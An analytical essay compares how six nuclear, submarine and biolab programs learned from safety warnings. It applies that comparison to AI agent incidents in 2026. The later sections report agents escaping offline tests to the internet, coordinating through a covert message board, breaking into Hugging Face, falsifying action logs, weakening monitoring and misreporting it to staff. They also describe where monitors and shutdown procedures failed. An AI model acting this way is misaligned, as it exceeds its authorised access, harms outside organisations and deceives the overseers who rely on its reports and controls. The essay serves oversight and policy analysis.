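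| **Outside leverage** | Mixed: Congress controls the money, but outside reviewers only advise | Mixed: Congress held hearings, but most inquiry records stayed closed | No: no outside body could close a laboratory | No: no outside body could demand changes | Mixed: critics got power levels lowered, after years of pressure | Yes: the secretary had to answer the Board, until it lost its quorum in 2025 |
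| **Recurrence** | Unknown: no reported reactor accident, but few data on minor faults | Unknown: no certified submarine lost, but no figures on floods | Mixed: fewer pipette accidents, but infections continued | Yes: the rods added power in tests in 1983 and probably again in 1986 | Unknown: about 200 incidents had no identified cause | Unknown: full production never resumed |
| **Time from warning to fix** | Unknown: 36 hours to a temporary fix, in a case that officials chose | Slow: 31 months to the first rules | Slow: over ten years for sealed cabinets | Slow: about 29 months, and only after the explosion | Slow: more than eight years planned for better training | Mixed: 22 months for training, after nine years of delay |
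| **Spread of the fix** | Mixed: central control, but one emergency procedure never reached Thresher | Mixed: fleet-wide rules, but Scorpion had no certificate almost five years later | Mixed: slow between buildings, wide outside the camp | None before the explosion, all reactors after it | Unknown: planned for all reactors, which then stayed idle | Mixed: action at Savannah River, slower at Hanford |

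Authority is the only condition that roughly matches the results. Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and Fort Detrick all learned something lasting and had at least some authority, while the RBMK program and Savannah River had almost none. No program met all four conditions. A stricter judge might lower Naval Reactors to "mixed" on reporting because of the cheating ring at Charleston, and then no program would have a clear yes on that condition.

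### The power to stop work

A program's formal structure explains little about whether it learned. Naval Reactors lets the designer regulate itself, while SUBSAFE divides those roles, and both have good safety records. The DOE's headquarters safety office was separate from production, yet it failed to order the shutdown of a reactor that was poorly understood. In both naval programs, people who understand the work well enough to find a mistake in it can also halt it without first proving an emergency. The DOE lacked people with that combination of knowledge and authority.

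At Savannah River, expertise and authority were separated. The headquarters team that understood the P-reactor's problem could only recommend a shutdown, while the local manager, who could have refused a restart, had no staff able to check Du Pont's physics.

The best single comparison is between the offices responsible for different systems on one submarine, Thresher. After a pipe failed on it in 1961, Rickover ordered welded joints for the nuclear systems, while the other offices kept brazed ones. They all had the same ship, shipyard, secrecy and warning, so the main difference was who was in charge. Rickover may also have had fewer pipes to change, but this comparison still holds more things constant than any comparison between two programs.

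The IAEA's advisers had more confidence in independent review. They wrote that a proper review of the RBMK would surely have revealed its design faults, and that a rule requiring independent approval of changes would have done much to prevent the accident. That may be true of a review in the early 1970s, before most of the reactors were built. By 1984 the faults were already known and the danger lay in leaving the rods as they were, so a power to approve changes would not have helped much. Someone needed the power to keep the reactors shut down until the designers changed the rods.

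Fort Detrick is harder to explain. Wedum had both the expertise and the power to stop work, yet people kept falling ill for more than a decade after he found a remedy. He used his power mostly against new projects, where little would be lost by stopping, and he worked for the organisation that would have had to pay for safer laboratories. A safety office's place in the organisation therefore still matters, because it affects how willing its staff are to use their authority. In SUBSAFE, the Navy's safety office found serious lapses soon after the Navy made it a separate organisation in 1985.

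### Reports that changed nothing

Reports alone are not enough for a program to learn safety. The designers and the other plants learned of the RBMK's rod defect within a few months, but nobody fixed it. Du Pont's incident summaries and Portsmouth's weekly progress reports achieved little more.

Honest reports may still be necessary. Nobody could correct the reactor chemistry aboard USS Hampton while the log was false, and no audit exposed the Charleston cheating ring before one sailor reported it. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots. It found that confidential reporting helped airlines learn, but pilots reported some kinds of mistakes more often than others, and airlines had the fewest opportunities to learn from pilots' poor decisions. The study covers only incidents that pilots chose to report, so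 it probably understates this gap.

Openness does not guarantee that a lesson spreads, either. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators learned that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) uses the case to show how differently two airlines can respond to the same information. Similarly, the IAEA's director general said Chernobyl showed that the USSR had not acted on the public lessons of Three Mile Island about studying operating experience, training operators and designing control rooms.

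### Is technical culture a cause or a label?

The IAEA's advisers coined the term "safety culture" while explaining why Chernobyl had exploded. Such an explanation can easily become circular if the explosion is blamed on poor culture and is also the proof that the culture was poor. The advisers even counted the disconnected emergency cooling system as a sign of poor culture, although they did not think it had affected the accident.

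Soviet psychologists compared Chernobyl's staff with those at other nuclear plants and found them typical. The advisers also assumed that the plant's practices were typical of the Soviet industry. If so, culture may help explain why the whole industry was at risk, but it cannot explain why this reactor exploded and others did not.

Hindsight also affects how people judge rule-breaking. In 2004 the oil company Statoil lost control of a well at Snorre A, a platform off Norway. Gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) attribute the loss of control to a culture of optimising business performance. About 35 people stayed aboard, broke several safety regulations to restore the main power, and brought the well under control. If the gas had ignited, investigators might have listed the same violations as evidence of a bad culture.

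A fair test has to measure culture before anyone knows the outcome, and researchers usually do this with staff surveys. In *Safety Culture* (2002), a review for the NRC's advisory committee on reactors, Sorensen described a widespread belief that culture affects safety. He argued that the field could not progress until it had defined safety culture and established a link between it and safe operation.

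Later studies found a modest link between safety culture and accidents. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three reviews that pooled earlier surveys. Better culture scores went with fewer accidents and injuries, with correlations from −0.22 to −0.39. Squaring these figures suggests that culture might account for about 5% to 15% of the variation in accident rates. Correlations with employees' reports of their own safe behaviour were higher, at 0.43 to 0.61, but people who answer favourably about their company may also answer favourably about themselves.

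Studies that followed organisations over time had mixed results. One covered only 13 offshore oil installations, too few to give a clear answer. In another, which ran for five years, a work group's safety climate (its members' shared view of how much safety mattered) predicted how safely they behaved. Their behaviour predicted accidents the following year, but climate did not predict the following year's accidents directly.

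Morrow and colleagues then tested the idea on the American nuclear industry. They collected 2,876 survey responses from 63 power plant sites and compared each site's average score with its performance at the time and a year later. The scores had statistically significant relationships with several measures of performance.

This is better evidence than an investigation after a disaster, but it has weaknesses. The researchers planned 22 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result (22 × 0.05 ≈ 1). With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the researchers expected correlations of only 0.20 to 0.30, so they could easily have missed real effects. Some of their performance measures, such as complaints from staff and inspectors' judgements about how a plant handled its problems, come close to measuring culture itself. Because serious accidents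 are rare, the study had to rely on milder events such as unplanned shutdowns.

Measuring culture inside one program is even harder. GAO's *Concerns About Reactor Restart and Implications for DOE's Safety Culture* (1990) proposed tracking whether Savannah River completed the tasks meant to improve attitudes, and using indicators that managers could compare over time. Completed tasks show that managers are busy but not that attitudes have improved, because staff can attend every course and still silence the alarms.

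Competence is easier to test than attitude, and there is better evidence that it matters. In 1981, a DOE task force recorded that reactor operators knew too little. This was seven years before the P-reactor's failed start-up, so the judgement cannot have been hindsight. Wedum's staff ran their aerosol tests before they knew which equipment was dangerous. In both cases, someone could have judged the program's technical skill before an accident.

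### A friendly Congress and a hostile one

Congress protected Rickover but became hostile to the DOE's weapons plants, at least from 1985, when Senator Glenn began his hearings. Rickover's program has the better record, but that does not mean friendly oversight works better. Congress probably liked Rickover partly because his reactors worked, and it turned on the DOE because its plants leaked.

Rickover's friendship with Congress gave him the money and political support to refuse shortcuts that admirals wanted. But there is little public evidence that Congress ever found a fault in his reactors that he had missed. Hostile critics of the Department of Energy found many faults, got the Savannah River reactors' power reduced, and created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

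Hostile outsiders can challenge a program only on grounds the law gives them. GAO reported that in March 1990 two environmental groups told the energy secretary they intended to sue to stop the K-reactor from running without a cooling tower. The Clean Water Act let them object to hot water in the streams, but they had no similar way to challenge the training of the reactor's operators.

Outside pressure seems to matter most when a program's leaders are the obstacle. Detrick learned without any, and SUBSAFE needed little once the Navy's own leaders wanted change. The DOE put off training its operators for nine years, then accepted the Board's recommendation on it within months. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the Board and did not fix the control rods until the explosion forced it to.

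### Rival explanations

Perhaps some programs learned because their mistakes were easier to see. Infections at Detrick appeared within days or weeks, and naval crews' radiation badges gave regular readings, while the RBMK's rods were dangerous only in unusual conditions. Commercial aviation gets even more feedback. The nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year from 1986 to 1996, according to Haunschild and Sullivan.

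Statistical studies seem to support the idea that organisations learn from frequent failures. *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. Haunschild and Sullivan studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that those whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. This applied mainly to specialist airlines, while generalists benefited more from other companies' experience and from better technology.

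*The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper on statistical methods, gives reason to doubt such results. Many studies test whether an organisation's running totals of successes and failures predict its next result. The paper applied this test to random data in which the chance of failure was always 1%, so no learning was possible. In one set of 1,000 simulated operations, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, three times the actual chance of failure.

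The false result comes from the way the totals build up. If we group the operations by the number of earlier failures, each group except the last is a run of successes ending in one failure, because a failure moves the next operation into a new group. The failure in each group therefore always comes when the total of successes is highest. As a result, past successes seem to make failure more likely, and past failures seem to make it less likely. A further statistical problem makes these false results look significant far too often.

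The paper lists the rocket and airline studies among those that use similar models, but it did not rerun them, so their conclusions may still be right. For liver transplants, it looked only at the next few operations after each result and found little evidence that surgeons learned from failure.

The frequency of errors also does not fully explain which closed programs learned. Savannah River had many incidents and learned little from them, while SUBSAFE improved after a very rare kind of disaster. Frequent errors make a hazard easier to notice, but someone still has to pay for the remedy.

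Sharing a danger may also make people more careful, but probably only when they know about it and have some power over it. Submariners live beside their reactor, and Krahn mentions that Rickover accompanied new ships on their first sea trials. But Chernobyl's operators and the staff at Savannah River also worked beside their reactors. At Detrick, the workers who washed glassware faced serious risks that most of them did not understand.

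Production pressure is a stronger rival explanation. Savannah River had to keep replacing tritium as it decayed, the RBMK's designers were reluctant to interrupt the electricity supply, and Portsmouth wanted Thresher back at sea. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents at his company within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having his aircraft de-iced. In the other, hurried mechanics forgot to put the engine covers back on, and the engines lost their oil. The company eventually traced both accidents to its emphasis on leaving on time.

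The Navy was also under pressure, and nobody has measured whether it faced less than the DOE did. If it faced less, its safety staff had an easier job.

Cost explains Detrick's delays quite well, because sealed cabinets were expensive, but it does not explain the two clearest failures. It would have cost very little to limit how far operators could withdraw the RBMK's rods, or to have a second engineer check the P-reactor's start-up prediction.

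The naval reactor program did have an advantage that others could not easily match. According to Krahn, officers joining its headquarters from university had to be in the top tenth of their class at a well-regarded school. He wrote his paper to persuade the DOE that it could borrow the program's methods of choosing and training staff, though he acknowledged a widespread view that the two organisations were too different for that. Even if the methods are easy to copy, there are too few such graduates for most organisations to recruit only from that group.

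Finally, some machines tolerate mistakes better than others. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) contrasts normal accident theory, which treats accidents as inevitable in complex systems, with high reliability theory, which holds that good organisation can prevent them. Rickover's designers aimed for reactors that stayed stable in a disturbance, whereas an increase in an RBMK's power could cause further increases. Rickover's crews might have had a much worse safety record if they had been running an RBMK.

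Better machines can also make a whole industry safer without any one company learning much. Haunschild and Sullivan give accident rates for eleven large airlines in both 1957–60 and 1981–86. All eleven had lower rates in the later period, and newer aircraft probably account for part of the improvement. But technical culture and authority partly determine whether a design is stable. Rickover gave up a sodium-cooled reactor because it leaked. The RBMK's designers planned safer control rods in 1965 but then built shorter ones.

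### Six cases and sixteen combinations

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. To isolate the effect of candid reporting, for example, we would need two programs that differed in their reporting but matched on the other three conditions and on the five rival explanations. If we count those explanations as yes-or-no conditions too, there are 512 possible combinations.

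Even a condition that matched the results perfectly could do so by luck. If a condition has nothing to do with safety and each program has an even chance of meeting it, the chance that it matches the results in all six cases is 1 in 64. With nine such conditions, the chance that at least one matches all six is about 13% (1 − (63/64)⁹).

The six cases are not fully independent either. The Navy ran two of the programs, and the weapons plants under the Board included Savannah River itself. With four independent cases instead of six, the chance of at least one lucky match rises to about 44% (1 − (15/16)⁹). These figures do not account for the temptation to adjust a rating once the result is known.

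The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write about programs that had disasters or are held up as models, and they tend to pass over the ordinary ones. Investigators of a disaster may treat weak oversight and poor reporting as its causes, although many programs without disasters may have had the same weaknesses. The comparison also depends heavily on the clean record of Naval Reactors, which is known largely from the program's own accounts.

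Comparisons within one program, such as between Thresher's two kinds of joint, avoid some of these problems. At Detrick, most of the remaining infections in the early 1950s were in buildings without the new cabinets. Dated documents also help because they show at which step a warning stopped, regardless of what happened in other programs.

### The claims that survive

From best to worst supported, five claims remain.

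1. **Reporting a hazard does not get it fixed.** One clear exception is enough to disprove the idea that it does, and the RBMK, Savannah River and Thresher all provide one, with dated letters or sworn testimony behind them.
2. **A closed program can learn.** Detrick greatly reduced accidents with pipettes, and the Navy rewrote its submarine rules while it kept most of the inquiry's testimony secret. How much secrecy slowed other programs is much less certain.
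3. **The power to stop work, in the hands of people who can check that work, matters more than formal independence.** Thresher's joints and the P-reactor's restart both support this. The evidence that it works over decades comes mostly from the two naval programs, which supplied much of their own record.
4. **Outside leverage can move a program whose leaders resist change.** Savannah River's lower power levels and retrained crews are the main evidence. But the contractor, the energy secretary and the demand for tritium all changed within a few years of each other.
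5. **A good technical culture prevents accidents.** Surveys show a modest link with safety, but the historical cases rely heavily on judgements that people made after the outcome. The case for technical competence, which an examiner can test in advance, is stronger than the case for attitudes.

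## How AI developers handled the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began admitting that their AI agents had accessed other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a long task by itself. In the most serious known case, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and happened during a test that should have kept the agents off the internet. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents get online without permission.

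As at Savannah River, the important question is where people stopped passing the warning on. OpenAI itself supplied most of the known dates, but many of them reflect badly on the company.

### Warnings from May to July

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how an agent in a training run tried and failed to get online on 8 May. The agent needed files from the internet to finish its task, which OpenAI had not meant to make impossible. On 12 May another agent with a similar problem left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. On 26 May agents reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

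Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses, and also noticed the board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. OpenAI had dealt with the part of the problem it could explain, as the DOE had when it let the P-reactor restart.

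OpenAI had noticed the hazard by late May, but reporting then broke down between the staff who had seen the board and the people in charge. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. Perhaps nobody had told them about it, or somebody had without explaining why it mattered. A better reporting channel would help mainly in the first case. The responders of 27 June also failed to understand the hazard, since they had many of the facts and still let the test run.

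OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it changed "could" to "should".

### The break-in and the first pause

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. By the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

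On 19 July a security tool raised an alarm about OpenAI's research network, where agents had gained administrator access to a computer cluster. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but staff investigating it found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its role the next day. It had discovered that role partly because its agents remained active after the break-in ended, although Hugging Face had also found traces that pointed to OpenAI and would probably have contacted the company anyway.

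From then on OpenAI acted quickly. It stopped the tests, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the unreleased model that had led the attack. It had overlooked another version from the same family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

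OpenAI also required automated monitoring of its most capable models' actions and written reasoning in every reinforcement learning run and test that used tools. When the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

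OpenAI already had much of this protection elsewhere. It monitored many major training runs and most internal coding work, and its products had filters and instructions to keep agents within bounds, but it had not extended these protections to the tests that led to the break-in. When it later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a reason to switch off some filters, since it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, but it could have monitored the tests without blocking anything. The omission resembles Naval Reactors' failure to extend its steam procedure to Thresher.

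OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence, because staff improved the monitor with hindsight to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alarm also reached responders on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and they did not stop the test.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

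They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, as the usual account held. Many agents could already produce the expected answer by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

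OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An impossible task had also led to the failed attempt of 8 May. Hiding the answers better would not have helped agents whose tasks had no solution. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely or for recognising that a task is broken, which addresses a cause that blocking routes to the internet would not remove.

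Some of the evidence was unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the staff, but investigators depend on the same records. The false chemistry log aboard USS Hampton had caused the Navy a similar problem.

OpenAI also asked the outsiders to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. The review excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. The three could explain what the agents had done, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted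 it. They took no payment. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which this review did not investigate.

### The failure of 20 September

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on the internet, despite OpenAI's network restrictions, while trying to identify the author of a blog post. The monitor detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began work three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the run continued for about two and a half hours.

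Detection had become much faster, taking 15 minutes in one case. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. However, OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route, and its monitor had rated some of them less severely than it should have.

Staff had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was searching for, they took this to mean that it had not reached the internet. Portsmouth's officers had made a similar mistake about Thresher's joints.

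The repairs OpenAI made after July held, but they were incomplete because the company had closed the routes it knew about without finding the rest. It had removed the software server from the research environment, and the September agent got out another way. OpenAI had said in August that its new controls were designed so that a single compromised workload or service could not, by itself, open a way to the internet, but a configuration error was enough to open one in September. The company then added two independent blocks, either of which should have prevented the escape.

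The exact weakness was new, but this was at least the third time since May that agents meant to be offline had found an indirect way out through OpenAI's own systems. The slow shutdown was a separate fault. The August rules gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alarm or pause the work, and this run lasted about five times as long.

OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In this second case, OpenAI acted on a warning before release, despite the commercial cost.

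During the second pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and finding so many weaknesses so quickly makes it likely that others remain.

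Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported three weeks later. By then METR and Redwood had published the results of a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

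The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре* (2026) reports that agents twice weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October, and that in the second case the agent gave staff a false report about it. This was a different fault from internet access, but it affected monitoring, the part of the system that had worked best in September.

OpenAI set out its safeguards again on 18 November. Training now takes place offline, and if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop is the more relevant change, because most of the delay in September came after a person had started reviewing the alarm, and the 35 seconds do not include the time someone takes to decide to act.

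OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sightings in late May to contain the July agents, and about 18 weeks to move training offline. The Navy and the Soviet nuclear industry each took around two and a half years to impose their first general fixes. But OpenAI had less time, since its agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the tests resumed.

### How long outsiders waited

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection. Other organisations waited longer.

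| OpenAI incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders heard | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after the victim had announced it | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, withdrew the model and paused some training |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, from a review of past activity | the government on 10 September | the review continued |
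| Edits to a German wiki | from mid-May | weeks before the press report | when researchers and Reuters made it public | OpenAI promised disclosure standards |
| Six further cases | spring and summer | 25 May to 9 August | September | OpenAI introduced a disclosure framework |
| Escape during training | 20 September | about 15 minutes later, from its monitor | within a week | OpenAI paused training, then moved it offline |

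OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident 84 days after an agent looking for figures on drug spending had got into the portal and opened some private files. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days, and then took another 30 to notify the government. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. The day before OpenAI notified the government, the company's head of global affairs had called for a law requiring "prompt written notice" to affected organisations (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

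In the wiki case, agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about the edits while it dealt with the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed OpenAI's different explanation in full. OpenAI said it had treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) largely as a research question to discuss in technical publications, and that it considered the wiki edits similar to cases it had already described. Both accounts may be true. Either way, OpenAI decided whom to tell based on the type of incident, when it should have given more weight to the effect on the forum.

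In September, OpenAI announced a new framework for reporting incidents. Any employee can now request an investigation and a public report, but technical staff decide which cases to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI may publish a report before it has solved the problem. One of the first six reports described models using a software repository as a message board. OpenAI had discovered at least three of the six cases on 25 May, more than three months before the announcement, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

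On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reported that these included the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the government data was public. It also found at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. Those users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company acknowledged that this did not justify the transfers.

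In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company had rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The growing count shows how much OpenAI's staff had missed at the time. It does not show that the agents were getting worse, because OpenAI was finding old incidents by searching old records. OpenAI let many of the affected organisations decide whether to go public, and several asked for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the full list.

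### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's competitors had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. Google confirmed a May incident only in September, after a press report. Meta had also revealed an incident by 19 August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

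On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These steps remove the danger while they last but do not correct a misconfigured test. They resemble the Navy's depth limits after the loss of Thresher more than the certification rules that followed. A lasting fix would have to catch a bad configuration before a test begins, and OpenAI's experience in September suggests that someone should try to break the new arrangement before anyone relies on it.

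The known incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google go back to April or May, before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, some of them in system cards, the technical documents released with new models. A competitor could have read those as research findings about OpenAI's models and not as a warning to check its own tests.

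## Which conditions frontier AI developers meet

Based on public evidence, no leading AI developer clearly met any of the four conditions in early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic partly met several. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less, so their ratings could be too high or too low. The table's ratings depend most on what developers have done, less on what the law requires of them, and least on what they have promised.

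| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent safety authority** | Mixed: a board committee can halt a release, but most directors also oversee the business | Mixed: executives have paused risky work, but they are also responsible for output | No: the company's own leaders decide | No: the company's own leaders decide | No: the company's own leaders decide |
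| **Candid reporting** | Mixed: many disclosures, often months late | Mixed: disclosed three breaches, at least one of them months late | Unknown: confirmed one incident after a press report | Unknown: few public data | Unknown: few public data |
| **Technical culture** | Mixed: skilled researchers, but staff misread alarms | Mixed: skilled researchers, but badly configured tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
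| **Outside leverage** | Mixed: new laws, a state lawsuit and limited outside access | Mixed: new laws, and wide outside access by invitation | Mixed: new laws | Mixed: new laws | Mixed: new laws |

### Who can stop the work

At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is safe enough, and executives decide. The Safety and Security Committee oversees them and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds allowed it.

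The committee has formal power, but its independence is doubtful. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page that criticises the company. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding a director who is not on the company's board. The nine who sit on both boards must protect the nonprofit's mission while overseeing a business with investors.

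The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, long before any release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for nonprofit control of OpenAI, argues that the nonprofit must answer for it because the attorneys general had secured commitments about this type of decision. OpenAI has since paused training twice and shelved a release. It announced these as company decisions, and it is unclear whether the committee ordered any of them.

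OpenAI has also added checks at earlier stages. Lehane wrote in September that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before it could be used more widely inside the company. That month OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before each frontier training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Like SUBSAFE's certificates, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but someone must be able to reject a weak one.

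Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so the policy would not commit Anthropic to pause when the pressure to take shortcuts is strongest.

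Six months later, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments anyway. It did more than it had promised, but executives who choose to pause can also choose to resume. Anthropic does have an unusual outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trust could eventually change who runs Anthropic, but electing directors takes too long to stop a training run.

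The other three developers made narrower promises in their 2025 safety frameworks. Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, and before using some of them widely inside the company. Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. xAI said it might shut down a system that made a catastrophe more likely. All three left these decisions to their own leaders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI, so a safety officer at either company would have little chance of overruling them.

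### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

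SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under this law.

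The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
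| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta. But it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred.

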